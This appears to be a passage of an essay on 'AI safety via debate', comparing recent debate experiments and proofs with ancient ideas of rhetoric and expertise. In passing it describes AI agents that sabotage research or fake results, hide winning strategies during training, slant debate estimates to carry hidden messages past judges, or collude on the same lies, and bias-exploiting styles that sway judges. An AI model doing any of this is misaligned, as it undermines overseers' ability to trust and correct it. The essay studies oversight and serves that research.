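One way to avoid the problem is to make the debaters write out the whole argument, but this gives up the short debates that made the method attractive. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the debaters' tasks. Alice, the "prover", still divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the "estimator", now estimates how likely each is to be true, and no longer has to say which is false. Alice then chooses one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They continue with that claim until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge. Alice gains points if Bob's estimate was wrong in the direction she said and loses points if it was wrong in the other direction, and the number of points increases with the size of the error.

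Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of her number into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. For simplicity, assume that one does, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice chooses one and says that his estimate is too low. She is probably right, but he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten again, he will be off by about 1 point. This obfuscation, which would have won her the debate under the old rules, now gains her almost nothing.

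Her other points come from the start of the debate, when Bob estimates how likely her original answer is to be right. She gains if his estimate favours her answer. If Bob plays well, then over many questions his estimate favours her answer only about as often as she is right.

An honest Alice also needs protection, since Bob could doubt everything she says. If he gives a true claim a low probability, she chooses that claim. He must then either keep doubting until a human judges the last claim or contradict himself along the way. She gains points in both cases, and because later rounds are worth more, catching him at the end makes up for what she lost earlier.

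An honest Alice can win only if she knows the answers to all the smaller claims and the human is right about the last one. Her argument also has to be stable, meaning that small errors in Bob's estimates make little difference to the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the claim that most published papers in a field support some assumption. If Alice counts 66 supporting papers out of 99 and the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a one in four chance of catching an error by checking one at random. If she counts 50 out of 99, a single error could overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

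If Alice has only an unstable argument, she loses on average even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their rules cannot separate true unstable arguments from false ones. Mathematical proofs tend to be unstable, since one wrong step can invalidate them, and for those they suggest computer-checked proofs. Their method is better suited to conclusions that rest on overlapping evidence. A good speaker in an Athenian court would also have wanted that kind of evidence.

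The guarantee also covers only the average over many questions, so Bob may still lose to a false claim on a particular one. He needs more computing power than Alice, and the amount he needs rises so steeply with the number of claims per round that she can make only a few at a time. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the coauthors later found and corrected the error.

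Li and colleagues remove the restriction to averages. In their version, Bob wins at once if he can show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks one of her claims at random, with odds he calculates from the structure of her argument, and they debate that claim in the same way. He never has to work out which claim is false. If every argument is as stable as the count of 66 papers, then at each level a lying Alice has at least a one in four chance of having to defend a false claim at the next. With three levels, Bob catches her in at least one debate in 64 on average, so a few hundred repeats would almost certainly catch her. Checking every claim could mean looking at 99 × 99 × 99, or nearly a million.

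Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules could do much better if people are only asked to judge particular claims. Delicate arguments will therefore remain a problem unless researchers find another way to use human judgment.

### What debate has to be combined with

Even perfect rules would not make an AI system safe by themselves. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written largely at the UK government's AI Security Institute, works out what else a developer would need. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The company trains the agent by debate to give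 honest answers.

The company first has to show that the agent has learned to debate as well as it can. An agent might avoid certain winning strategies during training, such as counterarguments it is trying to hide from people, so that training never reinforces them. Evidence that this has not happened would be an "exploration guarantee", but Buhl and colleagues admit they do not know how to get a reliable one.

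The company also has to show that debating well means giving correct answers. Prover–estimator debate is meant to ensure this, but it works only if the human judgments at the end are free of serious systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts. They limit the agent to questions about AI research, where they hope people are less biased, and exclude anything that involves a value judgment, which would rule out the debate about Mytilene.

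The agent could also change its behaviour once in use, so the company keeps holding debates about its work and retraining it. Some errors will remain, so the agent has to work in a setting where a few errors cannot cause a disaster. In the sketch, the agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. They use the paper only if it survives several debates.

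Buhl and colleagues say that their argument is "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases of this kind for neglecting established practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to most safety cases, because the sketch covers both training and use. But companies may be far from putting any of it into practice. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

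### What Athens did not have

If both debaters are copies of one model, developers can let each see the other's internal computations, whereas an Athenian speaker could only guess what his rival thought. Irving and colleagues think this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though a debater might still have trouble refuting them in front of the judge. Developers can also run the same debate twice with the speaking order reversed, which cancels any advantage from going first or last. Neither measure will expose a mistake that both copies make.

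Unlike an Athenian juror, the judge of an AI debate can reread the transcript, which may reveal more than false statements. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater with the correct answer can usually win in many ways, and can choose among them to serve some other purpose. For example, a debater who correctly argues that a drug works could keep picking studies that flatter one manufacturer. In the paper's mathematical model, the debater shades each estimate by too little to change the verdict, but the hidden message in these estimates grows clearer with every round. The researchers propose a check for slants that persist across rounds, which requires a record of what the debaters said.

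In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier theory has mostly left out how verdicts train the debaters. That theory describes debaters who already know how the judge decides, whereas in training they have to learn this from the verdicts. In many ordinary learning problems, each wrong label adds roughly one mistake to the learner's total in the long run. Lechner and colleagues construct debates in which each wrong verdict adds several, and they can make that number as large as they like by choosing a harder problem.

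Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random errors to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. The new result makes that assumption look less safe but does not refute it, because the wrong verdicts in the result need not be random and can fall wherever they do the most harm.

Lechner and colleagues also found problems that two debaters can never learn to solve as opponents, but can learn to solve after a fixed number of mistakes if they work together. Such a pair would be more like Socrates and a willing partner than like two litigants. But both would have to aim for the right answer, and developers have no direct way to reward that. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for being honest and decided against it. Without an independent definition of honesty, the two could agree on the same lies.

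## Does the true side win when both sides argue well?

The proofs behind AI debate assume that the judge decides the last small question correctly, and only experiments can show how often real judges do. Since 2022, researchers have run debates on questions with known answers, using people or weaker AI models as judges. In the simplest experiments, two copies of an existing AI model debate without further training, one arguing for the true answer and the other for a false one. This comes close to a comparison Aristotle could not make, between true and false positions argued equally well.

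Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe the early results as mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) showed people short debates about difficult reading-comprehension questions and found that the debates did not improve their answers. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and their judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text, and found that debates between stronger AI models helped weaker ones judge. But when Kenton and colleagues (2024) used questions with no hidden text, judges did not reliably do better with debate than when they answered alone.

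The clearest gains therefore came when the debaters could quote something the judge had not read. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that this advantage shrinks once the judge can see the passage. The debaters may have helped mainly by finding the relevant lines.

### Gains for the judge and advantages for truth

If judges become more accurate after a debate, that doesn't show that the true side had an advantage, and judges can become less accurate even when it did. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks filter germs less well than surgical ones. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of them. The judges gave a first answer, then either followed a debate between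 two copies of GPT-4o or talked to a single GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. The AI systems could cite scientific sources, and the judges could ask them questions.

Consultants who were right changed a mistaken judge's mind 75% of the time, while consultants who were wrong changed a correct judge's mind only 51% of the time. Despite this clear advantage for the true side, the judges' accuracy slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most judges had started with the right answer, so wrong consultants had more minds to change. A wrong consultant faced a correct judge in 140 sessions, but a right consultant faced a mistaken judge in only 83.

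The true side won 70.1% of the debates, but the judges had favoured it in 63.2% of cases before the debates began, so debating raised their accuracy by about seven percentage points.

Rahman and colleagues also report that final scores were higher with debate than with consultancy, by 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics. Both groups gained about seven points from debate compared with their own first answers. The gap is wider for the mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their score from 63.4% to 55.9%, while the sceptics improved somewhat with a consultant.

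### What the opponent adds

Most people had opinions about COVID-19 before taking part. Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects they expected to be less familiar, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft, and wrote pairs of statements about them, one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and later decided the idea would not work.

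Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The debater with the true statement pointed to Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976. The other argued that nobody can ban something that does not really exist. The researchers told the judges not to look anything up, so the judges had to decide for themselves whether Concorde was real.

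Five versions of the experiment involved 507 people in total. Among the 92 who judged alone and answered the question the debate was about, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain.

The 16-point rise overstates how much the debate helped. About half the judges started with a false general belief, such as that nobody had managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft, and this pulled their initial accuracy below 50%. If they had ignored the debate and tossed a coin, accuracy would also have risen, to about 50%. The final score is not far above that. With groups this small, chance could also explain the nine-point lead over consultancy.

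How the judges changed their minds is better evidence. The percentages below are calculated from the figures both teams published. The percentages for Rahman and colleagues cover only the judges with mainstream views.

| Experiment | Mistaken judges who switched to the right answer | Correct judges who switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43% | 13% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 42% | 36% |
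| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Judges in these debates switched to the right answer more often than they switched away from it. Had they tossed coins, they would have switched equally often in both directions, so truth does seem to have had an advantage. But debate corrected mistaken judges no more often than consultancy did. It helped because judges who were already right were much less likely to abandon their answer than under consultancy.

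This makes sense, because nobody objects when a consultant argues for a false answer, whereas in a debate someone always defends the truth. A mistaken judge also hears the truth in every debate, but hears the mistake defended too, and the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out. This explanation fits the sceptical judges less well, since they changed their minds in similar ways with debate and consultancy.

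In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after a consultancy, and from 58 to 68 after a debate.

### Voting and group discussion

Carro and colleagues tested whether a group judges better than one person. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and worked out how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

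Other participants each read a debate alone, then discussed the question in groups of two to four in an online chat lasting three to ten minutes. A coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute. Participants were right 52.0% of the time before reading the debate, 63.0% after reading it and 62.2% after the discussion.

Discussion therefore added nothing, but these figures hardly show that voting adds anything either. The people in the chat rooms had an individual accuracy of 63.0% before they talked, about as good as the majority votes. Accuracy rose more with voting mainly because the voting groups started lower. Votes weighted by confidence did slightly better. Confidence was a useful signal here, since judges who put theirs at 85 or more after the debate were right 75% of the time.

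### AI models as judges

AI judges would be much cheaper than people, but they gave less consistent results. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance might explain that drop. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The stronger models had probably seen most of the facts in training, so they learned little from the debates. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would also explain why the early experiments with hidden texts went so well. It does not explain why Gemma, which was right almost three-quarters of the time by itself, did no better than guessing after reading both sides.

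The researchers also instructed some AI judges to start from a false belief. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse, from 13.1% to 8.1%, but improved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20.2%. This is a poor test of how debate affects judges who actually hold false beliefs, because a judge that refused to change its mind may just have been following instructions. Rahman and colleagues had more success when they gave AI judges the backgrounds and opinions of particular kinds of people. Those judges reached 78.5% with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without a persona.

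Carro and colleagues had panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss each debate, with some judges starting from true beliefs and some from false ones. Judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time, but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from several companies and gave them different personas, minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. A developer who wants several AI judges should therefore probably avoid using copies of one model.

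Some weak AI judges may do better when the two sides cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two AI systems work through their disagreement step by step until they agree. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative format, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The weakest judge may have found it easier to check an agreed answer than to decide between two clever opponents.

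### Do better speakers help the truth?

An experiment in which advisers argued without an opponent gives some reason to doubt that truth does better as speakers improve. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss some of the questions with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. In one version, the adviser was either another participant or GPT-5, and always disagreed with the listener on the last question.

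| Adviser | Success with a true answer | Success with a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% |

GPT-5 did 13 points better than people at arguing for the truth and 30 points better at arguing for falsehoods. The experiment was too small to establish that truth has less of an advantage when the adviser is an AI, but the result is uncomfortable for anyone who expects truth to benefit as speakers get better.

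Part of the explanation may be that people argued badly even for true answers. They made false statements in 35% of those conversations, and one told a listener that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. When the AI argued for true answers, it made false statements in about 5% of conversations. When it had to defend a false answer, it made them in 96%, and there was no opponent to point them out.

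Some falsehoods are hard to defend however skilled the speaker is. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days, so it reaches half its final size on day nine. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to argue for day five, it conceded in 54% of conversations. We would expect this if, as Aristotle held, true things are easier to prove. But GPT-4.5 conceded far less often on most other questions. GPT-5 never conceded, though the researchers had dropped the sourdough question by then.

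Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that AI advisers succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for true answers and 71% when arguing for false ones. Nearly all of this advantage came from listeners who were already confident. Those who were 90% sure of a right answer were about 17 points harder to move than those equally sure of a wrong one. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point.

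That supports Aristotle's idea that truth gets its advantage from what listeners already believe. It also supports Plato's suspicion that the advantage disappears when listeners know nothing about the subject, which is when a developer would most want to use debate.

But these listeners heard only one side, and an opponent may matter most to people who are unsure. Rahman and colleagues found that judges with low initial confidence abandoned a right answer in 12% of debates, compared with 41% of consultancies. When such judges started out wrong, 62% switched to the right answer after a debate. Debate therefore strongly favoured the truth even among unsure judges.

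### Sounding persuasive and winning the argument

Speakers who impress an audience are not necessarily the ones who argue best. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) used 192 debates about British politics to rank 13 students and nine AI systems in two ways. In the formal ranking, a debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. For the other ranking, more than 3,000 people compared debate excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker.

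Readers ranked all nine AI systems above all 13 students. Under the formal rules, the AI systems dropped substantially, and the students were competitive with them.

The formal rules are close to dialectic, so Socrates would have preferred that ranking, but it does not measure truth either. The debates were about the proper role of government, so there were no known correct answers to score against, and a debater who refused to concede anything could not lose. The AI systems may have dropped in the ranking partly because they were more willing to concede a point, which is often good in an adviser.

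### Style and speaking order

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a persuasive manner leads judges to wrong verdicts, which the debates about British politics cannot show. The experiment used four short detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both could use any fact in the story but could not invent facts. The 369 judges had not read the stories. Each read one debate of six speeches, decided which suspect was guilty, and earned a small bonus if they were right.

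For each story the researchers produced one plain debate and 16 versions in which one debater used a style aimed at a known bias, such as mistaking length for quality. The debater accusing the culprit used the style in half of these versions, and its opponent used it in the other half. On average the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, though the real effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 14 points. The estimated effects of the four styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, but too few people saw each style to establish that it worked by itself.

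A style that helps both sides equally does not favour falsehood, and its effect might cancel out if both debaters used it. Liu and colleagues gave it to only one side in each debate, so we don't know whether it would. They also kept only debates in which the style had swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the side using it and none away from it, so a typical attempt to use it would probably have less effect.

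The side that spoke first won 71% of the verdicts in the plain debates, 67% when it used one of the styles, and 50% when the other side used one. So the styles did not extend the first speaker's lead, and mainly helped the second speaker catch up.

That lead may be a bigger problem than the styles. The judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the plain debates the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but their design cannot separate the effect of order from that of the stories. The debater accusing the culprit always went first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the same pattern would appear if the first two stories were easier to solve.

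Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time, because earlier work had found that taking turns can favour the second speaker. They also showed each debate in both orders, a sensible precaution against an advantage for either position.

Judges were right about 52% of the time across all the detective debates and about 51% of the time in the plain ones, barely better than guessing. The true side had no visible advantage over an equally skilled opponent. Nobody asked the judges for an opinion beforehand, so the experiment cannot show whether the debates improved their judgement.

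The choice of material is probably part of the reason. Mystery writers arrange the evidence so it seems to point to the wrong person, and for each story the researchers picked the innocent suspect whom readers had most often thought guilty. Thorp worried about cases like this, where a good debate about misleading evidence makes the wrong answer look likely.

The judges also had little idea when to trust themselves. The most confident were right less than half the time, unlike the confident judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Judges who said they knew detective stories and puzzles well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who said they did not.

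Noticing the manipulation did not help much either. Judges who correctly identified which side was using a style voted for that side less often, 48% of the time instead of 63%, but were no more accurate. This is understandable because the side using the style was telling the truth about half the time, so a judge who always distrusted polished arguments would reject some correct ones.

Physical evidence may have helped judges in one of the stories, about a stolen diamond necklace. The debater accusing an innocent colonel stressed his baggy suit with large pockets, while the debater accusing the culprit pointed to heel marks in the carpet. Of the 50 judges of this story who explained their verdicts, 34 relied mainly on physical evidence, and 29 of them were right, compared with four of the other 16. But in a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly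 worse than the rest, so it would be risky to tell every judge to rely on it.

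## Can a judge without expertise test those who have it?

Most judges in these experiments knew less than the debaters, but some still judged fairly well. This conflicts with Plato's *Charmides* (W.R.M. Lamb's 1927 translation), where Socrates argues that only someone who knows medicine can tell a doctor from an impostor (170a–171c). His argument does not depend on a crowd, a flattering cook or a water-clock, so it applies equally to a patient judge with a written transcript.

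Socrates is talking to Critias, a relative of Plato's, who has proposed that self-control is the knowledge of who knows what. Socrates can see why anyone would want this knowledge. People who had it would do only what they understood and leave the rest to those who knew how, so their households and cities would run without mistakes.

Socrates says that to test a doctor, you have to ask whether what the doctor says about health and disease is true and whether his treatment is right. Critias agrees that nobody could do this without knowing medicine. Someone who understood only what knowledge is in general might be able to tell that the man knows something, but not that he knows medicine. A doctor can therefore recognise another doctor, as craftsmen can usually recognise others in their craft, but people who don't know medicine have to guess.

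Critias probably gives in too easily. Patients can often tell whether they get better. At the start of the dialogue, Critias himself passed Socrates off to the young Charmides as a doctor with a cure for headaches. He presumably knew this was untrue because he knew Socrates, whether or not he knew any medicine.

The conclusion also fits badly with Socrates' habits. In the *Apology*, Plato's version of his defence speech, Socrates describes questioning politicians, poets and craftsmen and finding that they knew less than they thought. In a doctoral thesis comparing the two dialogues, Rasmussen notes that they seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether this sort of wisdom is possible and useful.

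### What an amateur can check

In *On Sophistical Refutations*, his book on bad arguments, Aristotle explains how someone who does not know a subject can test a person who claims to (172a21–36). He calls this examination. Every subject has consequences that people can know without understanding the subject, but that anyone who understands it must know. For example, many people who couldn't navigate a ship know that the Pole Star shows which way is north. If a self-described navigator doesn't know this, they can tell he is a fraud.

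An examiner can also use principles common to all subjects, such as the principle that two contradictory statements cannot both be true. If a doctor warns that a medicine is never safe with wine and then prescribes it with wine, the patient needs no medical training to object. Socrates caught Ion in much the same way. Aristotle observes that everybody tests others like this to some extent. He says amateurs know the common principles as well as scientists do, even if scientists think the amateurs talk nonsense.

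Examination can show that someone lacks knowledge, but not that they have it. Anyone who knows navigation knows about the Pole Star, so a man who has never heard of it does not know navigation. But knowing about the star does not prove that he knows navigation, because a fraud could learn about it and nothing else. Aristotle accepts this limit and says that the art of examining deals with ignorant pretenders rather than people who have knowledge.

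Passing the test can still be good evidence if most frauds would fail it. That is doubtful for AI debaters, because a language model has read about the familiar consequences of almost every subject and could answer an amateur's questions about navigation whether or not it could plot a course. Looking for contradictions is probably a better test, especially in a long debate.

Showing that a speaker is ignorant also doesn't settle whether his claim is true. Elsewhere in *On Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle says that an examination may reach a false conclusion because the person answering is ignorant. A quack might correctly say that a fever will pass, then contradict himself when someone asks him why. The questioner learns that he is a quack, but not whether the fever will pass. The judge of an AI debate has to decide whether the claim itself is true.

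Frauds can use general principles too. The philosopher Zeno argued that nothing can move. Aristotle imagines someone using Zeno's argument to deny that it is better to take a walk after dinner, and objects that the argument is not specific to medicine. But listeners who cannot answer Zeno might still think that a doctor defending the walk had lost. Aristotle says a similar argument in geometry can work on anyone who does not know what is possible in the subject, which is the position of most judges.

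### A novice and two experts

The judge of an AI debate hears two speakers, and both may pass every test the judge can think of. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) starts from the *Charmides* and asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice either has no opinions on the subject or does not trust their own opinions enough to use them.

An expert's argument usually contains some statements that only other experts can check, which Goldman calls esoteric, and some that anyone can check, which he calls exoteric. A novice who could confirm the premises and see that they support the conclusion would have "direct" justification for believing it. Goldman thinks novices will find this hard because so many of the premises are esoteric.

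A novice who cannot assess two experts' arguments may still learn something from how they debate. Suppose one expert answers every piece of evidence her opponent offers, while he never answers hers. Even if the novice cannot tell whether her answers are good, her performance suggests that she knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman calls this "indirect" justification. He warns that it is not conclusive, and that quick, smooth replies are an especially weak sign because well-coached witnesses can give them too.

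The novice can also look beyond the arguments, for instance at the experts' interests. Goldman cites research finding that 38% of studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions when non-profit organisations funded them, compared with 5% when drug companies did. Looking at interests would not help the judge of an AI debate much, since both debaters have the same incentive to win.

Agreement between experts matters more with AI, because developers can run many copies of one model. Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement is evidence only if she is more likely to agree when the first expert is right than when he is wrong. If a disciple agrees with his guru 90% of the time whether the guru is right or wrong, his agreement is not evidence. If he agrees 90% of the time when the guru is right and 45% when the guru is wrong, his agreement doubles the odds that the guru is right.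 Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic holds when both rates are known, and AI developers can sometimes measure them.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of expertise. When he was writing, ordinary people could not check a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. Similarly, people who could never repair a car can see that it now starts, and Critias could have made the same point about doctors.

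In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) replies that novices would need expertise to use this evidence as Goldman intends. Someone who rebuts every point a climate scientist makes may just have prepared well. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts every time unless the experts are skilled debaters too, and cites Guerrero's *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* for a similar objection. Track records can also mislead. If your brakes work after a repair, your mechanic can evidently fit brake pads, but you don't know whether the old ones needed replacing. Levy adds that when a track record is easy to read, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute.

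Levy thinks people can still use Goldman's kinds of evidence to extend their trust to new people and sources, which works if they trusted the right ones to begin with.

AI debate avoids part of Levy's objection. He worries about a smooth impostor facing an awkward expert, but two copies of one model should argue about equally well. If one clearly out-argues the other, it may well have the better case. But two equally skilled debaters may both answer every point, leaving the judge no difference to notice. Levy's point about lasting disputes is harder to avoid, since developers need debate most for questions that easier methods have not settled.

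### Weak judges and stronger critics

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested how much an expert's objection helps a weaker judge. One AI model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, read the solution, said whether it agreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Because the critic could agree with the proposer, both debaters could win. The consultancy version had no critic.

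The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles. Each puzzle illustrates a rule with a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so the debaters had no hidden text to quote.

Most of the solutions were right, so a judge who approved everything would have looked fairly accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore used a score called macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The table gives debate's gain over consultancy in points out of 100. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

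| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate | Judge did its own checking (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
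| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The researchers report gains of 7 to 16 points in the three successful pairings. The 7 comes from a second test of the larger Qwen pairing, without the instructions that had told the judge to be suspicious of the proposer. The judge's score after debate hardly changed, but its score after consultancy rose from 69 to 77. About half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from instructions that had made the judge worse at consultancy. In the two pairings without a clear gain, chance could have hidden one of perhaps three to five points.

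These results count against the *Charmides* because, for these tasks at least, recognising a good solution takes less ability than finding one. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one logic puzzle in eight, but it judged proposed solutions correctly 76% of the time when it saw no argument for or against them, and 92% of the time after a debate. Approving every solution would have been correct 63% of the time.

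### When the critic helped

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony. In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at this. In the other two it was about as good, so it could add little. When the researchers replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pairing with a model as strong as the critic, the gain from debate shrank from 14 points to 3.3 because the new judge did much better without help.

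In one programming task, the program had to connect a number of points in a branching tree so that the sizes of all the branches, including the whole tree, added up to a given total. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples in the question, tried one trivial case and approved a faulty program. In the debate, the critic objected that the program accepted totals too small to be possible. The judge then worked out that three points give a total of at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but that the program would accept 3.

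A critic raised a similar objection before the judge gpt-oss-20B, pointing out that a program gave the wrong answer when the input was zero. The judge falsely claimed that the program had a special rule for zero and approved it with 99% confidence. After hearing from a critic, this judge often repeated the debaters' claims as if that settled the matter. The figures for checking come from Claude Opus's labels of the transcripts, which nobody has yet compared with a human reader's.

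Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability may explain part of their success. The judges checked more in every pairing where the critic had an advantage than in those where it had none, so the experiment cannot show whether debate would help with only an advantaged critic or only a judge that checks.

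The critic's advantage might explain all five results. In the successful pairings, the judges scored within three points of the critic, which they could have done by copying its verdicts. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, so copying it would not have helped. The transcripts suggest that the successful judges did more than copy, but a better test would be to pair a strong critic with a judge that does not check the critic's work.

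### Is the judge an examiner?

A judge that follows up a critic's objection does roughly what Aristotle's amateur does. Even if it cannot write the program, it can work out what any correct program must do with three points and see that this one does something else. A single failed test is enough to prove the program wrong, but a judge cannot prove it right by running a few tests. Debate's gains over consultancy were similarly lopsided. Debate cut the share of verdicts that approved a wrong answer by 7 to 10 percentage points in the successful pairings, but changed the share that rejected a right answer by less than three.

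Claude Opus 4.5 is a partial exception. When it saw only the solutions, 21% of its verdicts were rejections of right answers. When it also saw the critic's opening statement, this fell to under 1%, although Claude approved slightly more wrong answers. Here the critic helped mostly by confirming right answers, which examination cannot do. The published figures imply that the critic agreed with 97% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones, so by Goldman's arithmetic its agreement nearly doubled the odds that an answer was right. For the Gemini critic the figures were 99% and 22%, so its agreement more than quadrupled the odds.

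Checking an objection is also close to what Goldman calls direct justification. His indirect kind, which here would mean judging who argued better from the exchange of rebuttals, seems to have contributed little. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches and left only the solution and the critic's opening, the judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time and did just as well.

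But these judges were not novices in Goldman's sense. The programming judges could solve more than half of the problems themselves, and the logic puzzles require no specialist knowledge. Someone who cannot read code might be unable to check an objection that these judges could. If an argument is obfuscated, even an expert critic may have no specific fault to show the judge.

The division of labour also differs from Aristotle's. His examiner thinks of the questions, whereas here the expert critic found the weak point and the judge only had to follow it up. In a preliminary experiment, Elasky and colleagues let a judge ask questions between rounds and found no significant effect on accuracy.

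Judges can also make mistakes when they check. In one debate, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the judge invented a bug and rejected it. Critics wrongly rejected good solutions in 3% to 11% of the programming debates and in less than 2% of the puzzle debates. Elasky and colleagues think the rates differ because an invented bug can sound plausible to a judge that does not run the code, while several worked examples make a false claim about a puzzle's rule easier to spot.

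The researchers chose programming and puzzles because they could check the answers. They consider the idea that debate would help in the same way with other tasks, such as designing experiments, an untested hypothesis. Even in programming, they had trouble checking answers. In an earlier experiment on a different set of tasks, debate seemed to make judges approve 90% of wrong answers, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced this to unclear instructions and faulty tests, some of which rejected programs that did what the instructions asked.

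Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers try the critic and the judge on a small sample with known answers before using debate on a new kind of question. This checks the critic's track record, as Goldman would advise, but it has the same weakness as the record of Levy's mechanic. A critic that reliably finds bugs in short programs may be much worse at finding flaws in a research plan.

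## What rewarding victory does to debaters

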